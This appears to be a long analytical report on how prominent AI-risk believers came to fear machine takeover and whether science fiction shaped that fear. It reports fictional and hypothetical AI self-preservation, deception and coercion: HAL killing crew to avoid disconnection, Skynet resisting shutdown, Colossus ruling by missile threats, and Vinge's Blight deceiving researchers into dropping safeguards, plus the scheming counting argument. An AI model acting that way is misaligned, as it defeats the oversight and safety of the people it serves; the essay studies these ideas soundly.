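Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an essay for *Wired* magazine, he dates his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar during a conference. Joy was sitting with the philosopher John Searle, and Kurzweil told them that technological progress would accelerate and that people would become robots or merge with them. Searle objected that robots could not be conscious, but a lack of consciousness would not make robots any less powerful. Joy had heard similar talk before and had thought of it as science fiction, but this time it came from an inventor whose record he respected.

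Kurzweil gave Joy part of the manuscript of his next book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Joy felt sure that it understated the dangers, and one passage it quoted troubled him most. The passage's author thought people would let machines make more and more decisions because the machines made better ones, until society became so complicated that nobody could run it unaided and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. The author expected this to happen without people deliberately handing over power or machines seizing it. Joy did not learn until the next page that the author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured one of Joy's friends. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but could not dismiss his reasoning.

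Joy mainly changed his mind about timing. Until 1999 he expected Moore's law to run out in about 2010, well before computers could match a human brain. Then the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as circuit parts, had become practical. Joy worked out that by 2030 computers might be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of his day. He combined this with a premise that the usual argument for fear doesn't need, that the most dangerous new technologies, such as robots, engineered germs and microscopic machines, can copy themselves, unlike bombs. He had also learned from a career spent trying to make software reliable that people overestimate their ability to design things. He proposed that humanity give up research into the most dangerous technologies.

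Joy expected molecular electronics to become enormously lucrative within a decade, and thought that molecular assemblers, machines that build objects out of individual molecules, were quite likely within twenty years. Neither happened. His expectation about computing power has held up better, but computers improved mostly because engineers made silicon transistors smaller and ran more of them in parallel, not because of molecular electronics. Joy only partly fits the group this report describes, because he wrote little about an intelligence explosion in his essay and feared a malicious person with a home-made plague at least as much as a superintelligent machine.

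### Yudkowsky's first allegiance

Yudkowsky began much further from his present view than Joy did. In *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*, the literary scholar Lee Konstantinou quotes Yudkowsky declaring in 1998, when he was about 19, "My first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity." He added that he didn't know whether the singularity would improve mortal species or take them apart for their atoms, and that he would side with the machines if he had to choose between them and people. Two years earlier, in *Staring into the Singularity*, he had written that "our sole responsibility is to produce something smarter than we are".

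He thought that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what was truly worth doing and then do it, so anything it did to humanity would be right. His *FAQ about the Meaning of Life* (1999) supports this with a kind of wager. If nothing is objectively worth doing, no choice is better than any other, so that possibility can be ignored when deciding how to act. If something is, a superintelligence is the best means of finding it, so people should build one quickly.

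The wager leaves out a third possibility, that things matter a great deal to human beings even though no truth about value would motivate every intelligent mind. In that case a superintelligence could destroy everything people care about and find nothing better to replace it. Yudkowsky's later fear is largely of this outcome.

His first doubts were about molecular nanotechnology. In *Raised in Technophilia*, an autobiographical essay he published in 2008, he recalls that in 1997 or 1998 he noticed fellow enthusiasts saying foolish things about how easy it would be to manage. But his alarm initially made him more eager to build AI, because he thought that only a superintelligence could protect people from nanotechnology. He also resisted any retreat from enthusiasm because it felt like joining people he despised, who sounded wise by calling technology's lovers and haters equally immature.

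In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute, which, as Konstantinou notes, he hoped would bring about the singularity. By 2001 he was writing about "Friendly AI", an early name for aligned AI, but he still regarded it as a precaution. He argued that researchers who weren't sure a design would be friendly should choose one they knew would be. He did not yet believe that a superintelligence could turn everything within its reach into paperclips. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he says that during this period he answered each objection with a new justification for the same plan and never admitted he had been wrong.

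### The optimisation process

One of those objections came from Emil Gilliam, who read a paper that Yudkowsky drafted in 2002 and pointed out that the AI in it thought much like a person. Yudkowsky answered that a completely alien mind would probably be too hard for human engineers to build, because they wouldn't understand what they were building. He later regarded this answer as an excuse, and compared it to the belief, among people who don't understand flight, that a flying machine needs feathers.

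He finally gave up his attachment to humanlike minds while writing a science-fiction story that he never finished. Its plot needed a physical effect that forced a particular outcome without thought or evolution. He already knew of two other processes that produce unlikely results, human intelligence and natural selection. From these three examples he arrived at the general idea of an optimisation process, which he defined as anything that squeezes the future into a narrow region of what is possible.

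The new idea mattered because it contains no reference to wisdom. While Yudkowsky thought of an AI as something that has goals, he could easily imagine it wondering whether its goals were good, or realising that its programmers had meant something else. When he thought of it as an engine that steers the future, he could see no reason why it would do either. Such an engine would have a model linking actions to outcomes and a utility function, a rule that scores the outcomes. With a different utility function, the same engine would steer the future somewhere else. Bostrom named this the orthogonality thesis nine years later.

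Yudkowsky then re-examined the AI he had designed in 1997. He concluded that it would have wiped out humanity and turned everything it could reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. This outcome would make sense if the machine gathers tools while it waits to discover a worthwhile goal, and none exists. It is an early example of instrumental convergence, five years before Omohundro's paper.

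Yudkowsky changed his mind about whether extinction by machines would be bad, not only about how likely it was. In 1998 he had already accepted that the machines might take people apart, and he sided with them anyway. As a teenager he assumed that a superintelligence would have a good reason for whatever it did. He later stopped believing that intelligence brings good values, and in 2008 he wrote that his old design would have killed everyone "pointlessly".

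In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, published five days after *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky describes his horror at how close his intentions had come to disaster. He had been sincere and had worked hard, but nothing in nature would have stopped his machine from killing everyone if he had known how to build it. He still wanted to build a superintelligence, but decided that it required far more precision than he had imagined and that other well-meaning researchers were as dangerous as he had been.

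Yudkowsky's insight was sound, but it concerned a kind of machine that nobody has built. In 2003 he pictured a mind with a separate place for its utility function, where a programmer could put either human values or paperclips. Neural networks have no such place, so a programmer can't write a kind goal into one, or a murderous goal through a mistake in a single line. The argument that removed his confidence in good outcomes therefore did not by itself justify confidence in bad ones. For that he also needed the claim that training fails to instil the intended goals, and most of the evidence about that came later.

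### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton had worked on neural networks since the 1970s, helped make them the basis of modern AI, and joined Google in 2013. In May 2023, aged 75, he announced that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how his words affected Google. He told Cade Metz of the *New York Times* that he used to think machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. He also said that part of him regretted his life's work.

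Hinton explained the change in most detail to Will Douglas Heaven of *MIT Technology Review*. For decades he had assumed that artificial networks were poor imitations of the brain and would improve as they became more like it. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, made him suspect that they might already be better at learning than the brain. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and he thought the largest language models had at most a trillion, yet GPT-4 held hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person. Digital systems can also share what they learn faster than people, who have to teach one another in words. If 10,000 copies of a network are each trained on different data, they can pool the changes to their connections, so that every copy gains what all the others learned.

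The comparison of connections is weaker than it looks because GPT-4 had trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Its greater knowledge may therefore have come from more training rather than a better learning method. Hinton replied to objections of this kind that a trained model can learn a new task from a few examples, as people do. His point about sharing is stronger because it follows from how digital computers work and doesn't depend on how good any particular model is.

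Working systems prompted Hinton's change of mind, but they were evidence only that machines were becoming more capable, not that they would be hostile or impossible to control. He was already pessimistic about control. At a meeting in 2015, which Raffi Khatchadourian described in the *New Yorker*, Hinton said that he expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070 and counted himself among the hopeless about what would follow. He observed that less intelligent things had a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. When asked why he continued his research, he answered that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". In 2023 he brought forward his estimate for human-level AI, and a problem he had left to later generations became urgent.

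### A researcher who became less worried

Few well-known people have described moving from fear to hope, but Alex Turner has described a partial move. He wrote his doctoral thesis on how to prevent AI systems from seeking power, and his theorem on the subject became one of the best-known formal arguments for fearing AI. In *Many Arguments for AI X-Risk Are Wrong* (2024), he wrote that the field of alignment rested partly on confused ideas.

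His main target was the counting argument, which holds that a system that behaves well in training is probably scheming. The reason given is that many possible goals would lead a clever system to behave well in order to gain power later, and few would lead it to behave well sincerely. Turner replied, as did Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope in a related essay, that the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion about neural networks in general. The great majority of functions that fit a network's training data give nonsense on new data, so counting them would suggest that networks never learn anything useful. The outcome depends on which functions training tends to find, and counting the possibilities doesn't reveal that.

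Turner rejected an argument that had helped to alarm people, but he kept much of his worry and did not become a hopeful believer. His p(doom) is still 25 per cent. Hinton has also become slightly more hopeful. In 2025 he suggested that people might survive alongside superintelligent machines if developers gave the machines something like a mother's instinct to protect her child, though he admitted that he didn't know how anyone would do it.

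### What the accounts can prove

"From hope to fear" describes Good and Yudkowsky fairly well. They already expected superhuman machines, and came to fear the singularity when they stopped believing that the outcome would be good. The phrase fits Joy and Hinton less well, because they had mostly been focused on other things and had thought such machines were remote. They became afraid when they came to believe that the machines were near.

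The accounts show what each person came to believe more reliably than why. Yudkowsky wrote his at least five years after the events, on a blog that taught readers how to reason, and a story about a clever young man who fooled himself suited that purpose. He says in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that he isn't sure of the order of events or even the years, and that people who were there had already corrected him once. The LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* places the final realisation in 2003. His writings from the time show that he began as an enthusiast and was taking Friendly AI seriously by 2001, but not that a plot device in an unfinished story changed his mind. The change may have been more gradual than he remembers.

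Joy's essay also gives reason to be cautious about memory. When he reread *Engines of Creation*, Eric Drexler's 1986 book on nanotechnology, he was dismayed by how little he remembered of its long section on dangers. He wrote that he became anxiously aware of the great dangers of the coming century only in 1998, yet he had told a nanotechnology conference in 1989 that scientists could not ignore such ethical issues.

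These changes of mind also don't independently confirm one another. Vinge built on Good's work, and Yudkowsky took up the idea of a singularity after reading Vinge as a boy. Books by Kurzweil and Moravec alarmed Joy. Hinton is the most independent of them. His expertise makes his judgement of what neural networks can do worth taking seriously, but it gives him much less authority on whether people could control a superintelligence, which nobody has tried to do.

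People who hear the same arguments and stay calm rarely write essays about it, so published accounts make these arguments look more persuasive than they are. Joy mentions two such people. When he took his worries to his friend Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer, Hillis told him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Kurzweil had chosen the Kaczynski passage for his own book, yet he still gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through".

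## Machine-takeover stories and how far they shaped the worried believers

In 2023 the cryptographer Matthew Green complained that the people talking about AI safety either worried about biased content or "saw Terminator too many times". Many critics share his suspicion. In *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the philosopher Irina Spiegel thinks people overestimate the danger of a machine that chooses its own goals and wipes out humanity, and notes that many dystopian stories about AI are in circulation. *Orga is not Mecha* (2024), by the literary scholar Teresa Heffernan, traces the AI industry's talk of extinction to fiction.

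If dystopian fiction made the worried believers afraid, they met frightening stories before they became afraid, and similar people who read less, or read more cheerful books, turned out calmer. That comparison with similar people is the hardest part to check, because almost everyone in a rich country has seen a murderous computer on screen. It also matters which stories people mean, because the machines in them take over for quite different reasons.

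### How machines take over in fiction

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labour. In the play, a company sells millions of robots, which are artificial workers made of flesh and blood. As they replace people, humans stop having children, and universities petition for limits on production. The shareholders refuse, and governments want more robots for their armies. The robots then revolt and kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands. The behaviour of the shareholders and governments is closer than the revolt to Vinge's worry that competition would drive people to build machines they feared.

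In James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984), the American military has put a computer network called Skynet in charge of its defences. Skynet decides that all people are a threat and starts a nuclear war. When the survivors are about to win, it sends a robot back in time to kill their leader's mother. The 1991 sequel adds that Skynet attacked after its operators, alarmed by how fast it was learning, tried to switch it off.

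In other stories, machines take over without revolting. The robots in Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947) follow a Prime Directive to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They obey it so thoroughly that they take away sharp tools, then cars, then any work that might tire or disappoint anyone. Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence in fiction* describes them scrutinising every human action and lobotomising people who resist, to make them happy. Their inventor built them to end war and protected their central controls so well against human meddling that he can't reach them himself. Among the older stories, this is the closest to a failure of alignment, because the machines do exactly what their maker wrote down. Isaac Asimov took a kinder view of a similar idea, a law requiring his robots to put the good of humanity first.

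In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the American government gives a computer control of its nuclear missiles because a machine won't panic, and seals the computer off so nobody can tamper with it. Colossus discovers a Soviet counterpart and demands a link with it. When the two governments cut the link, the machines launch missiles until the humans restore it, and afterwards they rule the world by threat. Colossus grows more intelligent, but its power comes mainly from the missiles people gave it.

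In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 runs a spaceship bound for Jupiter. It reports a fault that the astronauts can't find, and they discuss disconnecting it where they think it can't hear. HAL reads their lips and kills all but one of the crew. The film barely explains why. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name, mission control had ordered HAL to hide the purpose of the voyage from the astronauts, and HAL, built to report the truth, could not reconcile the two demands. An article in The Conversation discusses the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's view that creativity requires feelings, which would mean that no computer could redefine its mission at its creators' expense. Clarke's HAL, however, keeps its mission and tries to follow conflicting orders, which requires no feelings.

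Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) features a mind that nobody can fight. Human researchers open an ancient archive and follow its instructions for building ever more powerful programs. They watch closely for deception, and the early programs behave well. One character later guesses that the programs leaked onto the laboratory's network and altered the information on it, making the most cautious staff look incompetent and using false emergencies to persuade the others to build more with fewer safeguards. The resulting mind, called the Blight, takes over whole civilisations and acts through their inhabitants. Vinge described something very like the treacherous turn 22 years before Bostrom published *Superintelligence*.

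Critics mention *The Terminator* most often, but it is one of the stories least like the argument that Yudkowsky and Soares make. They think people would lose before they knew there was anything to fight, so they don't expect a war with robots, and they expect a machine to be indifferent to people rather than hostile. If worried believers had got their fear from films, they would probably fear what films show. Their scenarios are much more like Williamson's magazine story and Vinge's novel, which far fewer people know.

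The resemblance could mean that written science fiction influenced them, but it doesn't show which came first. Vinge was a forecaster as well as a novelist, and a year after the novel he argued in his essay that nobody could keep a superhuman machine locked up. He may have put a worry he already had into the story.

In the distant past of Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, people destroyed the thinking machines and made it a capital crime to build another. Herbert called this revolt the Butlerian Jihad, and many readers think the name refers to Samuel Butler, whose novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that destroyed its machines for fear that they would evolve past their owners. Butler got the idea from reading Darwin.

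### What the worried believers say they read

One of the earliest warnings by a computer scientist refers to Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage, a passage that Muehlhauser (2012) includes in a history of such warnings. Turing added that this would happen in the way Butler describes. In another talk that year, he considered keeping the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but thought that even then people should feel greatly humbled as a species. The AI researcher Yorick Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, discusses this remark alongside HAL and argues that science fiction belongs in the debate. But Turing seems to have used the novel as an illustration. He expected the machines to win because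 they would not die and could learn and sharpen their wits by talking to one another.

Good relied on fiction a little more. In 1965, immediately after stipulating that the ultraintelligent machine be docile, he called it curious that so few people made this point outside science fiction, and added that the genre is sometimes worth taking seriously. He mentioned a story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job, and answered that such a machine could still improve itself bit by bit with new equipment. His remark suggests that he had met the control problem in stories, though he may not have first learned of it there. The problem did not frighten him much at the time, since he still wanted people to build the machine.

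Vinge's idea that prediction has a limit came partly from a practical problem in writing fiction, and he didn't need another writer's dystopia to frighten him into it. In the 1960s he published a story about a chimpanzee with artificially enhanced intelligence and wanted to follow it with one about the first enhanced human. The editor John W. Campbell told him that neither he nor anyone else could write that story. Vinge came to agree that an author can't describe the world as a far more intelligent mind would make it. In his 1983 article he wrote that the singularity already troubled science-fiction writers, who needed to put a nuclear war into any story set more than a century ahead to keep the world intelligible.

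Vernor Vinge's novella *True Names* (1981) influenced many technologists, though mostly on subjects other than machine takeover. The journalist Kevin Kelly (2010), in *Singular Visionary*, reports that veterans of the early internet credit it with shaping their ideas about privacy, anonymity and multiple identities. Its villain, the Mailman, turns out to be a program that American intelligence researchers had left running, which slowly grew until it could threaten the world. That makes the novella a machine-takeover story, so its effect on Yudkowsky is a good test of the claim that such stories cause fear.

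*Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a 1998 post from the Extropian circle that is almost certainly Yudkowsky's, describes that effect. Its author had grown up with Ed Regis's *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, an amused non-fiction book about people who hoped to live for ever and settle space. He wanted to upload his mind, build his own planet and explore the galaxy. Then he borrowed *True Names* from a library, and a sentence on page 47 changed his outlook by making earlier dreams of the future look unimaginative. The sentence begins with the same words that Vinge used to introduce the singularity in 1983, so it probably comes from Vinge's commentary in the collection rather than from the story. Reading it did not make Yudkowsky afraid, and in 1998 he was declaring his allegiance to the singularity over humanity.

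Yudkowsky gives the fullest account of his earlier reading in *Raised in Technophilia*. His father used to say that if the present system had existed a hundred years earlier, it would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle industry. At nine he read *A Step Farther Out*, essays by the science-fiction writer Jerry Pournelle, who argued against forecasts of famine and exhausted resources. He sums up what he took from Pournelle as "Hope. Optimism. Looking forward to a brighter future." He learned to divide the world into scientists and engineers, who had raised living standards, and people like those who had once opposed vaccination and steam engines.

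Yudkowsky also asks readers not to blame science fiction, Pournelle or his own father for his mistakes, by which he means his early overconfidence, not his later fear. Pournelle had warned many times that one badly sealed pressure suit kills its wearer in space. The young Yudkowsky ignored this because it happened to minor characters while the hero usually survived, so if fiction misled him, it did so by making him feel safe.

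His argument in the nanotechnology dispute that first made him think about extinction didn't depend on the plot of any story. When others said that walls of diamond-like material would make defence easy, he replied that diamond does not stop a nuclear weapon, that attack had been easier than defence since 1945, and that people had failed to secure even computer networks, where they could observe every one and zero.

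Joy's account fits the simple claim that stories caused the fear even less well. His essay mentions the science fiction of his youth with affection, including Asimov's robot stories and *Star Trek*. After his conversation with Kurzweil, he remembered Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a biologist takes revenge with an engineered disease, and the Borg, the half-mechanical conquerors in *Star Trek*. He then asked himself why such disasters, a staple of the genre, had not worried him before. He changed his mind because of a prediction by Kurzweil, a respected inventor, and a new estimate of computing power, and the stories looked alarming to him only afterwards.

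Other accounts do not mention fiction. Luke Muehlhauser, who later ran Yudkowsky's institute, describes spending a week looking for counterarguments to the intelligence explosion before he accepted it. He had already read the philosophers David Hume and Joshua Greene, and concluded from them that an arbitrary AI would almost certainly not share human values. He then quit his job in Los Angeles and moved to Berkeley. Bostrom, according to Khatchadourian's profile, became serious about ideas as a teenager when he found an anthology of German philosophy in a library. Hinton explained his alarm by comparing GPT-4 with the brain.

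Several of the best-known worried believers read a great deal of science fiction. By their own accounts, it made them expect an extraordinary future, and they became afraid later and for other reasons. These accounts may be unreliable. The believers have a reason to play down the influence of films, because critics use *The Terminator* to mock them, and they may not know what influenced them. But Yudkowsky freely admits how much his childhood reading affected him, which critics could have mocked just as easily.

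### What AI researchers read

Personal essays come from people with a story to tell, so interviews with people chosen by a researcher are a useful supplement. For *What AI researchers read*, Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty working AI researchers in Britain about what they read for pleasure. They found that literature played a part in six areas: the researchers' choice of research, their reasons for entering the field, how their communities formed, and how they explained their work, thought about ethics and pictured the future of society.

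*Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you* (Dillon, 2022) gives examples of researchers who drew on much more than robot films. One wanted to work in robotics because of Asimov's stories and hoped to become a real-life Susan Calvin, his robot psychologist. A team working on networks read William Gibson's *Neuromancer* and wanted a "cooler interface", though the novel did not give them their research ideas. A researcher who studied how computers might recognise emotion said Agatha Christie had helped her understand people. Others mentioned Gustave Flaubert's *Madame Bovary* on ethics and Andrei Tarkovsky's films on the nature of minds.

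None of Dillon's examples describes a researcher frightened by a story. *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator* come up mostly as stories researchers have to deal with when they talk to the public, either by using them as a starting point or by explaining how little they resemble the research. When the interviewees pictured the social effects of their work, they mentioned Kim Stanley Robinson's *Mars* trilogy and Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which immensely intelligent machines look after people who lead long, free and pleasant lives. One large British research centre has named communal areas after Asimov and Banks, and an interviewee took this as a hint that she ought to read them.

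Twenty people are too few to show how common any of this is, and Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard presented the work as a pilot study. They interviewed AI researchers in general, few of whom are likely to be worried believers. Their most useful finding here is that the same genre affected readers in different ways. Dillon also warns that stories about direct influence are often wrong. Clarke proposed the communications satellite in a letter to a technical magazine in 1945, for example, though people say he invented it in a story. His fiction did inspire Minsky to spend six months trying, unsuccessfully, to design a space elevator with scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.

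Hopeful believers read much the same books. Kurzweil says the *Tom Swift Jr.* adventures, in which a young inventor always finds an idea that saves the day, taught him that ideas can solve any problem. Musk named SpaceX's landing ships after spacecraft in the Culture novels, and Hassabis has praised the same series. Musk has both warned that AI might destroy humanity and founded a company to build it, so his taste in novels is a poor guide to how frightened he is. Authors can't control how readers take their books. The novelist Charles Stross told Nautilus that fiction about achievable futures is more often a "horrible cautionary warning" than a desirable destination. He gave Neal Stephenson's *Snow Crash* as an example of a future that people could build but shouldn't.

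### How much of the fiction is frightening?

If stories about AI were nearly all dystopian, wide reading might frighten people whatever their temperament. Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 works, both fiction and non-fiction, and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
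| Immortality, or a much longer life | Inhumanity, the loss of one's identity |
| Ease, a life without work | Obsolescence, when nobody needs human workers |
| Gratification, when AI fulfils every desire | Alienation, when people no longer need one another |
| Dominance, or power over others | Uprising, when the machines turn on their owners |

Cave and Dihal think control determines whether a hope turns into its matching fear. In Williamson's story, for example, the robots promise ease but leave people with nothing to do, because nobody can overrule them. The uprising in *R.U.R.* and *The Terminator* is only one of the four fears Cave and Dihal describe, and worried believers seldom mention another, alienation. Someone who learned to fear AI from the whole genre might well worry about loneliness or unemployment instead of extinction.

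Cave and Dihal organised their material in pairs, which doesn't mean that half of all stories are hopeful. One terrifying film may also affect people more than several pleasant novels. Cave and Dihal argue that these stories can influence how people develop and regulate AI even when they have little to do with the technology, but a survey of what stories contain can't measure their effect on audiences.

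### Whether films change what people think

Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young tried to measure how popular films and series affect opinion, although they studied autonomous weapons, not superintelligence. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of exploiting Hollywood to scare people. Carpenter and Young describe their survey of a representative sample of 1,000 Americans in Good Authority, a political-science site. They asked which films and series each person had seen from a list that included several with killer robots. Half the sample answered this before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and the other half answered it afterwards. They also tested whether the phrase "killer robots" produced more opposition than a neutral description.

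Neither the phrase nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, and their opposition was stronger when the questions about films came first. But this held only for the most dedicated fans. When people explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical reasons.

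An earlier survey by Carpenter, reported in openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*, had similar results. Of 1,000 Americans, 55 per cent opposed autonomous weapons, nearly 40 per cent of them strongly, and 53 per cent supported a campaign to ban the weapons. Changing the campaign's name made no difference. Carpenter concluded that people fear killer robots because the robots themselves are scary, and that campaigners were voicing a concern the public already had.

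These results are good evidence that a film reference isn't enough to frighten the public, but they can't exclude a small effect. With two groups of 500 and opinion split fairly evenly, chance will often produce a gap of up to about six percentage points. The experiment also measured the effect of reminding people of films they had seen years before, not the effect of watching them. If *The Terminator* had frightened the whole country in 1984, both groups would have brought the same fear to the survey, and comparing them would not have revealed it.

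The finding about dedicated fans matters most here, because many worried believers resemble them far more than they resemble the average American. Carpenter and Young did not decide who watched the films, so the link between heavy viewing and opposition may arise because people who already distrust such weapons enjoy films about them. The order of the questions was random, so its effect is better evidence. It suggests that reminding fans of fiction affects their judgement about policy. However, this result comes from a small part of the sample, where chance findings are more common, and it concerns weapons that armies were already developing.

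Other experiments have exposed people to dystopias directly. Jones and Paris (2018), in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, found across three experiments that dystopian fiction made people readier to justify radical political action, especially violence. It did not reduce their trust in politics or their sense that they could influence it. So fiction can change attitudes, at least for a while. But Jones and Paris studied stories such as *The Hunger Games*, in which the oppressors are human governments, and readers may decide that rebelling against a tyrant is justified without expecting a tyrant to appear. The worried believers' distinctive belief is a forecast, and none of these experiments tested whether fiction produces forecasts that last for years.

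### Scientists who advised film-makers

Scientists helped shape at least one of the stories that are said to have frightened them. Kubrick consulted computer scientists, including Good and Minsky, while he was making *2001*. Minsky later recalled that the original set for HAL was colourful and covered in labels. He told Kubrick that a real computer of that kind would probably consist of many small black boxes, because it wouldn't need labels to know what was in them, and Kubrick replaced the set. In Clarke's novel, HAL exists because Minsky and Good, who are named in the text, discovered in the 1980s how machines could grow their own neural networks.

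Good published his paper on the ultraintelligent machine three years before the film came out, so a viewer who left the cinema afraid of HAL was responding partly to scientists' expectations. Heffernan calls the influence circular, because Kubrick was at first taken with the scientists' vision of evolving, immortal machines, and his film then shaped research in the field. Kubrick consulted AI scientists again in the 1980s, during one of the field's periods of disappointment, for the project that became *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*. Heffernan reads that film as a dark fairy tale about a company that clings to the myth of turning machines into living beings.

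This history weakens Heffernan's own claim that the fear of extinction has fictional roots. If scientists helped to create the machine in *2001*, its similarity to what worried believers fear may come from Good as much as from Kubrick. Heffernan also thinks the fear is a psychological displacement that lets people in the AI industry avoid admitting responsibility for the environmental and social damage they cause. That may be true of some executives, but it doesn't fit Turing or Good very well, since they wrote their warnings before there was an AI industry. She also offers no way to tell an unconscious motive from an honest mistake.

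### Fear, vocabulary or shared taste

Fiction might have supplied the fear itself, as Heffernan believes, or only the words and images people use to express it. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, answered Green's complaint with a version of the second explanation. People judge an unfamiliar problem by the examples that come to mind most easily, and history contains very few examples of a new technology ending the world, so experts and the public both turn to fiction. The investor Ian Hogarth, for instance, compared AI development with risky virus research in a *Financial Times* essay but also mentioned *Jurassic Park*. When the rapper Snoop Dogg heard about Hinton's warning, he asked whether he was in a movie. Drezner is surprised only that people don't mention *The Terminator* more often.

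Drezner's explanation accounts for why people who aren't afraid of AI mention *The Terminator* as readily as people who are, which the fear theory can't explain. It also fits Turing's use of Butler and Joy's belated memory of the Borg. But borrowed words can influence what people think. Spiegel points out that computer scientists, philosophers and novelists use "intelligence" and "autonomy" with different meanings. An engineer may call a weapon autonomous because it works without an operator, while a reader of science fiction imagines a machine that makes its own decisions. Drezner cites research suggesting that people do not process fiction and non-fiction in fundamentally different ways, so vocabulary and fear are harder to separate than his argument requires. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 gave people a real example, so if Drezner is right, worried believers should now mention Hugging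 Face more often and Skynet less often.

A third possibility is that one temperament leads people both to science fiction and to the singularity. Someone who enjoys thinking about the far future at fourteen will probably read novels about it, and may later join a mailing list about it, without the novels causing that later interest. Yudkowsky supports this when he says that his personality determined which of Pournelle's lessons he absorbed. A shared temperament would also explain why Carpenter and Young found an effect only among dedicated fans. Temperament can't be the whole explanation, though, because a particular book sometimes makes a difference. Yudkowsky was already a keen reader of futurism when he borrowed *True Names*, and he says it changed his plans.

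The size of *Terminator 2*'s audience also shows that seeing the film isn't enough to make someone a worried believer. The film took more than $500 million at cinemas worldwide in 1991. At five dollars a ticket, that is about 100 million tickets, before television and video. Even a generous count of worried believers would be a tiny fraction of that. The film could still be a cause, just as smoking causes lung cancer even though most smokers never get it. Researchers know that smoking is a cause because they compared smokers with people who didn't smoke, but that kind of comparison is hard to make for films that almost everyone has seen.

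The timing is more informative. Hinton and many others became alarmed in 2023, when the most famous films were decades old but the machines had recently changed. GPT-4 may have revived a fear people acquired in childhood, but it would still be needed to explain why they became worried when they did.

Comparing worried believers with hopeful ones would be more informative than counting cinema tickets. Suppose that one adult in twenty reads a lot of science fiction, but that four in five believers do, whether they are worried or hopeful. Heavy readers would then be 76 times as likely as other people to be worried believers, but this would not show that the books frightened them, because hopeful believers would be just as likely to be heavy readers. The reading would explain only why both groups take the singularity seriously, not why one fears it and the other longs for it.

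Those proportions are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. The testimony of Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and Joy suggests the real ones would be roughly similar, since all three grew up on optimistic science fiction and only two became afraid. A useful survey would ask both kinds of believer which stories they read, at what age, and when they first thought that machines might kill everyone. It would also need to include sceptics who had read the same books.

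## Whether a story can count as evidence

Yudkowsky argued that a film gives no one a good reason to be afraid, even if it frightens some people. He did so long before critics began to accuse his allies of having watched too much *Terminator*. The mistake, in his view, is to treat events in a story, or "fictional evidence", as if they showed what is likely in the world. According to *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, he coined a name for this mistake in a 2003 talk. He explained it in an October 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*.

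### How the fallacy works

When Yudkowsky tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, more than half the time people first mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. None of them thought the stories were true. The problem is that a storyteller picks events because they will hold an audience. Yudkowsky quotes a 2002 paper in which Bostrom asks when anyone last saw a film about humanity suddenly going extinct, without warning and with no other civilisation to replace it. Bostrom thought this might be much more probable than heroes fighting off an army of robots, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch.

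A reader who knows about this bias still can't simply correct for it, because an author has to settle every detail. The characters may be ignorant, but the author can't write "I don't know" about what happens next. In a parody by Yudkowsky, the hero boards an alien spacecraft carrying a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, an iron crowbar with 20 per cent and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45 per cent. A careful forecaster has to think this way, but readers wouldn't tolerate a story written like this for long.

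People recall a story as if someone had observed it. A person who objects that building a very clever AI led to nuclear war in *The Terminator* is treating the film as a historical precedent. "The movie is not believed, but it is available," Yudkowsky wrote. Nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the war in the films, yet people reason as if the war had happened on another planet much like Earth. He once caught himself doing the same. Someone had argued that brain–computer interfaces wouldn't make people much cleverer, because the most advanced character in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, and then realised that he was making excuses for a fictional character. The only fair conclusion was that Vinge chose to write the character that way, perhaps for reasons unrelated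 to his best forecast. A novel is therefore some evidence of what its author thinks, but as a forecast it is only as good as the author's reasons.

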